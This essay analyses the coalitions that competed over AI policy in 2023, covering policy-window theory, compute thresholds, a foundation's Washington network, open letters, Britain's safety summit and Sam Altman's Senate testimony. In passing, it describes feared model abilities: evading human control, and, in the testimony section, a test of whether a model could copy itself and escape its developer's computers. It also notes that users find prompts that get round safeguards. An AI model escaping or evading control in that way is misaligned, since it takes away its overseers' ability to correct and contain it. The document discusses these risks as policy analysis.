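# How rival coalitions competed to shape AI policy in 2023

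## What opened the 2023 policy window, and who tried to fill it?

In 2023 several organised groups competed to decide how governments would respond to a new generation of general-purpose artificial intelligence. The contest began with ChatGPT, a chatbot released by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. It had over a million users in its first week and 100 million in January 2023, according to *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS (Allen and Adamson, 2024). By the end of 2023 the United States had an executive order on AI, the United Kingdom had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union had settled the terms of a comprehensive AI law. Officials who had given advanced AI little thought wanted proposals quickly. Several groups had some ready: people worried about human extinction, the companies building the most capable models,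 security analysts watching China, civil-rights organisations and defenders of freely published software. They disagreed about what the problem was, and so about what government should do.

### How a policy window opens and closes

A policy window is a short period in which officials are willing to act on a problem and look for ready proposals. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* set out the multiple streams framework. Kingdon argued that noticing problems, working out options and choosing between them are separate activities that run at different speeds and in no fixed order, like streams that only sometimes meet. He rejected the textbook sequence, in which a government notices a problem, has its civil servants work out the options and then picks the best. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis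 and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) describes the result in Kingdon's account as solutions looking for suitable problems.

In the problem stream, people try to persuade officials that some condition is a matter for government. Worsening statistics, bad news about existing programmes and focusing events all help them. A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention, usually a severe accident or crisis. ChatGPT was an unusual one because it was a product launch rather than a disaster. It let millions of people see what the technology could do without making clear what was wrong with it.

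A focusing event does not always open a policy window. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a Brookings Institution review of this literature, Signé (2026) reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that much depends on whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. In late 2022 the groups were very ready but the harms were far from clear, a combination that favours a fight over definitions. Herweg and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from ambiguity, which more information cannot reduce because the same circumstances can be seen in several ways. For example, another year of data on chatbots would not have settled whether the issue for a senator was extinction, job discrimination or China.

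Specialists meanwhile work out proposals in the policy stream, mostly unnoticed. Kingdon called this setting a "policy primeval soup", where researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts float ideas, recombine them and drop most. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe how advocates use lunches, circulated papers, hearings and draft bills to make an idea familiar and remove the parts that others object to, a process known as "softening up". The ideas that survive look workable, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance with elected politicians. Softening up takes a long time and attention shifts quickly, so advocates may have to finish a solution before anyone in power asks for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published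 its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. No agency writes such a document that quickly, so NIST had started long before most of Washington cared about the subject.

The political stream consists of whatever makes officials willing or unwilling to act: who governs, the balance in parliament, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it. The mood in spring 2023 was uneasy. Allen and Adamson cite an April YouGov survey of more than 20,000 Americans, in which 46 percent were concerned that AI could cause human extinction and 69 percent supported a six-month pause in its development. A much-publicised letter calling for such a pause appeared within weeks of the survey and may have influenced the results, but politicians could still see that the public was worried.

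A policy window opens in the problem stream when an event or a bad indicator forces attention, or in the political stream when the government changes or the public mood shifts. A good proposal cannot open one by itself. Once a window is open, policy entrepreneurs try to attach their favoured solution to the current problem. These are people or organisations that promote a solution with persistence and some luck. Someone in elected office must then take up the solution and look for a majority. Most windows close before anyone has used them. According to Kingdon, this happens because officials believe they have dealt with the problem, or try, fail and decline to spend more effort on it. It also happens when the event fades from the news, the people who cared leave office, or no acceptable proposal is available.

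Kingdon's theory explains how issues reach the agenda but not what happens next, which matters for 2023 because many issues that reach the agenda go no further. Later scholars, whom Signé surveys, add a second stage, a "decision window" in which politicians bargain over adoption and in which vetoes and party numbers matter. Cairney and Zahariadis question whether such a flexible metaphor can be defined precisely enough to test. They also point out that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution exists. If so, the streams are less separate than the metaphor implies, and a coalition with a finished proposal helps to create the problem it offers to solve.

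A rival theory, Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, emphasises alliances. It holds that people inside and outside government form coalitions because they share beliefs about what policy should achieve, and that these coalitions compete for a decade or more. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) examine how this works on a new issue that has no policy yet and no settled view of which authority should handle it. They expect beliefs on such an issue to be fluid and fragmented, and allies to be drawn together by common opponents or material interests as well as by shared beliefs; earlier work describes "coalitions of convenience". Frontier AI was close to being such an issue in 2023. Its coalitions were people and organisations that shared a view of the problem and pushed for similar policies, some coordinating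 closely and others barely in contact.

### From ChatGPT to the EU deal

Allen and Adamson's chronology supplies most of these dates.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 26 January 2023: NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
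- 4 May: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet meet President Biden.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before Congress.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- 21 June: Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announces a framework for AI legislation.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2, a model that outsiders can download.
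- 21 July: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 13 September: Schumer holds the first of his AI Insight Forums.
- 17 October: The United States tightens its controls on chip exports to China.
- 30 October: Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, which the EU formally adopts in 2024.

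Some AI policy was under way before ChatGPT existed. The AI Act had been in the making for two and a half years by the time of the December deal, and the United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip technology for China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Policymakers in Brussels therefore had to decide what to add to a bill already in negotiation to address the new systems. Congress had no comparable bill near a vote, which left much more room for anyone offering draft legislation.

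### Licences, compute thresholds and open weights

The sharpest dispute of the year was over licensing. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. A reporting duty is weaker because the developer only has to tell the government what it is doing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time), gives the economic case for going beyond reporting. Competition rewards companies that skimp on safety to reach the market first, and if a very capable system fails, most of the harm falls on people who had no share in the gains. The first objection to licensing is that an agency with the power to refuse applicants can also keep newcomers out, intentionally or not.

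A licensing rule needs some test of which models it covers, and nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. Hence the compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations that go into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single sum such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

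where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main thresholds of 2023 were higher, 10²⁵ in the EU deal and 10²⁶ in the American order, and crossing them brought extra duties, with no licence involved. A developer can work out the figure in advance, which is the attraction. But compute is a rough stand-in for danger. Better training methods get the same ability out of fewer operations, and a small model trained on hazardous biological data may deserve more concern than a large one that writes advertising copy.

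Weights are a model's parameters after training, stored as a file of numbers. A company that keeps the file and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, alter the model or cut a customer off. If it publishes the file, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can run it on their own machines, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Researchers and small firms value open-weight models because they can inspect them and build on them without asking permission. Requiring a licence to release a model would burden open-weight developers most, since they would have to answer in advance for whatever strangers might later do with the file. People in 2023 usually called these models "open source", although the training data often stayed private.

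### Five coalitions and their overlaps

Each coalition had its own framing, a way of describing the problem that made its preferred remedy look natural.

| Coalition | The problem as it saw it | Preferred remedy | Typical organisations | Main route to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Developers may lose control of advanced AI, or others may misuse it, with catastrophe or extinction as the result | Licences, mandatory testing, in some cases a pause | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI | Expert papers, staff and fellows in government offices, open letters |
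| Frontier developers | A powerful technology needs public trust and rules that its makers can live with | Voluntary commitments, testing standards, licences for the most capable models only | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft | Chief executives' meetings, testimony, technical advice |
| National-security hawks | China may overtake the United States in a technology with military and intelligence uses | Chip export controls, investment limits, faster military adoption | Center for a New American Security, Special Competitive Studies Project, parts of the Commerce and Defense departments | Posts inside government, official commissions, think tanks |
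| AI ethics groups | AI already discriminates, enables surveillance, squeezes workers and concentrates corporate power | Civil-rights protections, audits, bans on some uses, enforcement of existing law | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute, American Civil Liberties Union | White House science office, regulators, legislators with civil-rights interests |
| Open-source advocates | Rules built on speculative fears would leave AI in the hands of a few companies | No licence to publish models; rules on harmful uses instead | Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Company lobbying, public letters, sympathetic European governments |

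The map simplifies a good deal, because funders, staff and think tanks worked across coalitions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the safety work, also paid to found a Georgetown University centre whose research on chips and China served the hawks. Heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and three days later joined OpenAI and Google in making commitments to the White House. The coalitions kept shifting after 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents frontier developers presenting themselves as essential to national security and linking rivalry with other states to the domestic rules they wanted.

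In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject the best-known division in the AI debate, between "safety" and "ethics", as a false binary. In the caricature, one camp cares only about extinction and treats it as a technical puzzle, while the other cares only about bias and inequality and dismisses other concerns as hype. They identify many other camps, including security professionals, libertarians, start-up investors and people from outside rich countries, and find that the two famous ones both distrust corporate self-policing and support many of the same proposals. The paper argues for cooperation and leans towards common ground, but it also identifies a disagreement that goodwill does not resolve. Safety advocates generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while the ethics side thinks this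 negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Licensing large models will therefore seem proportionate to people who hold the first view and needlessly burdensome to those who hold the second.

*How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) divides the debate differently, between people who trust government to write good AI rules and people who expect such rules to protect incumbents. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which is on the sceptical side, but the paper's examples do not depend on his sympathies. A UK parliamentary report on language models cited the firm's evidence on regulatory capture, in which policy is bent to an industry's interest, alongside similar evidence from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that had rarely agreed with the firm's co-founder. The two organisations shared an objection but had no common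 remedy, and alliances of that kind are far better at blocking bills than at writing them.

Policy texts mix different concerns, just as people do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores documents on five themes, including safety, national security and civil rights. NIST's framework scores 59.7 for safety and 58.2 for civil rights, and the EU AI Act scores 58.1 and 55.6. These scores are so close that a law's vocabulary is poor evidence of which coalition prevailed.

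### Adoption, durability and causal contribution

It is easy to claim that a group influenced policy. Advocates and their funders want the credit, and opponents tend to exaggerate an adversary's power. So many proposals also circulate, in what John Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup", that almost every adopted idea resembles some earlier paper.

Adoption is the easiest to judge. Signé counts a policy idea as adopted when government chooses it over competing alternatives and makes it formal public policy. Statutes, executive orders and voluntary pledges differ in force, so the kind of instrument matters as well as the wording. A provision is durable if its substance was still in effect in late 2026, even under a different name. Causal contribution is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether the same thing would have happened without the coalition's preparation.

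In an invented example, a government issues an order in October 2023 requiring any company training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours. A safety institute had published a draft of the rule in 2021, and one of the institute's former fellows worked in the ministry that wrote the order. The rule is narrow, but it was clearly adopted. It is also partially durable, because when a new government revokes the order in 2025, the ministry keeps the reporting duty under an older export law, with a deadline of seven days.

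The text of the order does not show whether the institute's draft led to the rule on theft reports, because the wording would be the same either way. If the intelligence services had demanded such reports since 2020, some such rule was probably coming anyway, and the institute supplied a number and a deadline. If nobody else had raised the matter, and officials' emails show them looking for usable language a week before the signing, then the draft made the difference, and the fellow perhaps mattered more than the draft.

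The measures of success must be reversed for coalitions that want to prevent a rule. Open-source advocates mainly wanted to prevent licensing, so the outcome to explain is the absence of a licensing requirement, and durability is how long that absence lasts. But most proposals fail without anyone defeating them, so crediting the opponents requires evidence that the proposal could have passed, with a draft text, a sponsor and enough votes within reach.

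## What had safety advocates prepared, and how did it reach officials?

Safety advocates had been preparing for several years. Researchers had worked on rules for AI systems more capable than any then in use, and a wealthy foundation had funded think tanks and technical staff in government offices. In the spring of 2023, advocates also appealed to the public with two open letters on the dangers of AI.

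### Rules for models that did not yet exist

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the most detailed version of safety advocates' regulatory ideas. It described how a government might oversee models that could seriously endanger the public. Anderljung and colleagues meant models able to help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, spread highly persuasive disinformation or evade human control. They judged that no model on the market had reached that level, but that the next generation might.

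Most AI rules apply when somebody uses a model in a sensitive setting, such as a police force or a power station. "Frontier AI Regulation" argued that this would be too late for frontier models. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers scale a model up, and nobody can test for every possible task. Users also keep finding prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Models spread quickly too. Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator would therefore have to watch how companies develop models as well as how customers use them.

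The paper proposed three measures. Companies, academics and civil society would develop safety standards together. Developers would register and report their work so that regulators could anticipate new systems. An authority would enforce the standards, either by penalising companies that broke them or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to consider standards and reporting straight away. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could be too burdensome. The plan was easier for officials to accept because those who disliked licensing could adopt the reporting duty without the rest.

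"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that rules could start by covering models trained with a very large amount of compute. A footnote gave 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold, which was probably more than any model had used by then. President Biden's executive order used the same number three months later, although its drafters could have chosen it independently as a round figure just above what existing models had used. The paper acknowledged that its definition of the models to be covered was too imprecise for a law.

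They also relied on dangerous-capability tests. Testers choose a harmful ability, such as planning a cyberattack, and try hard to make the model display it. Outside experts examine the model too. The results determine whether the developer releases the model freely, adds safeguards or holds it back. Testing has to continue after release, because users discover ways to get more out of a model. For example, language models solve harder problems when a user tells them to reason step by step. The authors admitted that no robust and comprehensive set of such tests existed yet. The tests were the least finished part of the plan, but licensing depended on them, because a regulator would need their results to justify refusing a licence.

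The paper has 24 authors, seven of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Others worked at universities, a law firm, the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Not every author endorsed every claim. The group included people who knew how the models worked, but this also meant that staff of the companies facing regulation had helped design that regulation. The authors themselves warned that regulators' lack of expertise could lead to regulatory capture and that regulation can make incumbents more powerful. They suggested remedies including subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before regulators take jobs in the industry.

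Some officials had seen a licensing plan well before July. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet; RAND said it was not yet final. Bordelon reported the email that October in *Politico* (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing openly to the House Science Committee. By September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put a licensing requirement into their legislative framework.

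The idea of approving AI systems in advance predates ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain systems beforehand. In 2023, safety advocates added a detailed proposal for frontier models and people who could explain it to congressional staff.

### A foundation's network in Washington

Congress and the agencies employed few people who could judge such proposals. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had been paying to fill this gap. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give priority to catastrophic risks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October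 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

Open Philanthropy's largest commitment in Washington was to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Press reports usually put this support at $97 million for 2019–2021, with $55 million for the launch and $42 million in 2021. The funders' own pages add up to $101.9 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the first $55 million, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* another $8 million, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* the remaining $38.9 million. CSET studied security and technology in general, but Open Philanthropy classified the first grant under "Potential Risks from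 Advanced AI". CSET says that by the time of the 2021 increase it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped recruit CSET's staff, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He had few training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and set aside nearly $3 million for its first cohort in 2022. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks and then looked for a host office or think tank. If both sides agreed, Horizon paid for a one- or two-year placement, usually at a base salary of $105,000.

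By October 2023 some of these fellows were working for the people who would write AI legislation. Bordelon found that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others had gone to the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and to two congressional committees with a large say over AI. Two fellows attended Schumer's September forum, which excluded journalists and the public. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reviewed the programme with a view to supporting it, found that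 all the fellows who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | Bordelon |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | First Horizon cohort | Nearly $3 million | Bordelon |
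| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Bordelon |
| April 2023 | RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | Bordelon |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | Bordelon |
| 2023 | Horizon, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures | $11.8 million | Washington Examiner |

These sums were large for a subject that few politicians followed, but not by Washington's standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The timing probably mattered more than the amounts. CSET was four years old when Congress began looking for experts on AI, and Horizon's first fellows were already trained.

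### The conflict-of-interest charge

The funders of this network also had ties to the companies that AI rules would affect. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Bordelon reported that critics saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write AI laws. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help create a licensing regime that only a few companies could satisfy.

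Those accused denied the allegations. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and he called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided. He said that rules on frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic the most, because smaller developers would not have to follow them. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

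Bordelon's evidence is inconclusive. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the senator's licensing plan. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners", which would be odd if Moskovitz's network was promoting licensing for Anthropic's benefit. Influence is a concern even without greed, because a foundation that pays for much of a small field's expertise can shape what Congress hears even if everyone involved is sincere.

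Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the accusation in July 2024, writing to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to government while still paying them. Agencies had reported finishing the executive order's early tasks with only 150 new AI hires, and Cruz suspected that outsiders had done much of the work. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he alleged that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors. He relied mainly on press reports, including Bordelon's, and treated Moskovitz's philanthropy as if it were an AI company. His own committee had hosted a Horizon fellow and then hired the fellow full-time.

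Cruz had a better case on transparency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the lending scheme was useful but that the government did not know how often agencies used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Zwetsloot had already answered the accusation of donor influence in November 2023, when he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned down money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes.

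Cruz later questioned two of the organisations behind the ideas. In September 2024 he wrote to RAND about its reported part in drafting the executive order. According to the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In November he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI, a British organisation that had lobbied in Washington, should have registered as a foreign agent. GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

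The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records released under freedom-of-information law. It reported that Matheny, CSET's founding director, had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET while serving in the White House in 2021–2022. Buchanan worked on AI policy and helped to design the chip export controls. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so donors were not paying for his work. Buchanan said that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and he noted that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The *Examiner* acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean that its donors had dictated anyone's views. The records do show how few people worked in the field. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake,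 reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the March letter calling for a six-month pause, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research, though these demands received less attention. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually passed 31,000.

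No leading laboratory paused, but the letter made it easier for politicians to raise the subject. The Conservative MP Damian Collins, for instance, cited it in the House of Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers kept it short because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise without seeming eccentric.

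*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed. The three chief executives could sign the statement because it committed them to nothing, but that also meant it gave officials no guidance on what to do. A minister who took it seriously still had to ask someone for a remedy, and the signatories were an obvious choice.

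### A pause, a licence or cooperation

Safety advocates disagreed about that remedy, and some thought even the pause letter was too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, declined to sign it and argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by military means if necessary. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* recounts that critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes on countries that broke a treaty imposing the halt, and that he denied it.

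Supporters of licensing accepted that companies would go on building stronger models and wanted government to set the conditions. Matheny and Alstott took this position, and in October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter calling for licences. Others preferred to influence the companies directly, by writing papers with their staff, working for them or, in Moskovitz's case, investing in them. He told Bordelon that strategic investments could draw attention to safety and help advance it.

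Much of this disagreement was about how far to trust the developers. Anyone who wants to test a frontier model needs its owner's cooperation, which is harder to get while campaigning to stop the owner's business. But people who believed that no one yet knew how to control such systems had reason to fear that cooperation would make a reckless race look respectable. Advocates also disagreed about what was politically possible. A reporting rule needed only one government, whereas a pause required rival companies, and eventually rival countries, to stop together.

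Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, moved between these positions. He signed the pause letter in March, and within months he was running a government team that depended on the laboratories for access to their models. The argument continued, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The call has gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

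### Britain's turn to frontier risk

Safety advocates had their quickest success in London. British AI policy had concentrated on bias, transparency and economic growth for years. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and called specific rules for the models behind chatbots "premature". The government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first purpose was to give Britain its own capabilities and spread the use of reliable AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes what happened next. It is partly an account by participants, because all three wrote for GovAI and Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

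In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak to discuss the severity of existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018. In June Sunak announced an AI safety summit for November. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, adopting "frontier", the safety researchers' term for the most capable models.

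Inviting China caused a dispute within Sunak's party. Conservative hawks opposed it, while his advisers thought an agreement without China would mean much less. It was also unclear whether Beijing would accept. China did send a delegation to Bletchley Park, and it joined the United States, the EU and others in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which had 29 signatories. The non-binding declaration noted particular risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology and the need for international cooperation on safety. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models, and the governments planned further summits and a regular scientific report on the risks. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the world's first government body of its kind.

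Civil-society groups objected to the summit's whole design. On its eve, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups, that called it a missed opportunity. They complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few large companies a central place. They were concerned about harms that were already happening, such as an algorithm dismissing an employee or a lender profiling applicants by postcode. Their criticism described the summit fairly, since the government had deliberately restricted it to frontier systems. Other evidence is needed to test the distraction hypothesis, which holds that the summit also drew effort away from present harms elsewhere.

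The British government was easier to persuade than the American one because fewer people had to agree. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons controls the government's programme, and Sunak needed no new law to redirect the taskforce, appoint its head or invite other leaders to a summit. In Washington, a licensing law would have had to pass two chambers and several committees, so it was worth paying for a network of fellows in many different offices. Sunak was also receptive. He had taken office weeks before ChatGPT appeared, had many contacts in Silicon Valley and was looking for sources of growth and a role for Britain after Brexit. A safety summit brought Britain international prominence at no cost to its companies.

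The laboratories' chief executives deserve some of the credit, since they had direct access to Sunak and brought him the proposal for a summit. Safety advocates had prepared a definition of the problem and people who could run the new body. They did not get binding rules. Sunak had enough power to create a safety institute quickly, but also enough to rule out legislation. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" for warning of grave dangers and then leaving companies free to decide.

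## What did the frontier developers propose?

Some frontier developers asked for a licensing law that would bind them. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate the AI industry, and within ten days OpenAI and Microsoft had published proposals. Google, Anthropic and IBM favored other approaches. By the end of July, the leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House.

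### Altman before the Senate

Altman's proposal grew firmer during the hearing. His written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces with a transcript, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. It did not mention a new American agency. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who also testified, was the first to call for one. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared powerful models to nuclear power plants, which require a licence to build, and asked whether Altman would accept an agency to oversee his work. Altman said he would be enthusiastic.

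When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to meet safety standards that included specific tests a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

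Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Sam Altman on which models a licensing law would cover. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to move it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, the second of which is a very broad category. Altman had already told Josh Hawley that the persuasive power of such models was among his greatest concerns, yet he told Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for what models could do in 2023. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence.

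Altman also wanted to spare smaller companies, open-source projects and independent researchers, although he thought some rules might still apply to them. When Peter Welch asked about the risks of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American companies down while China advanced, and might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a start-up could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few other leaders. Marcus named regulatory capture as another risk. Altman told Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier brought benefits as well as danger, because there would be fewer to watch. Axios reported in July that smaller companies and researchers feared licensing would keep the number small.

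He rejected the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, arguing that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. A licence suited developers better than a pause because they could keep working.

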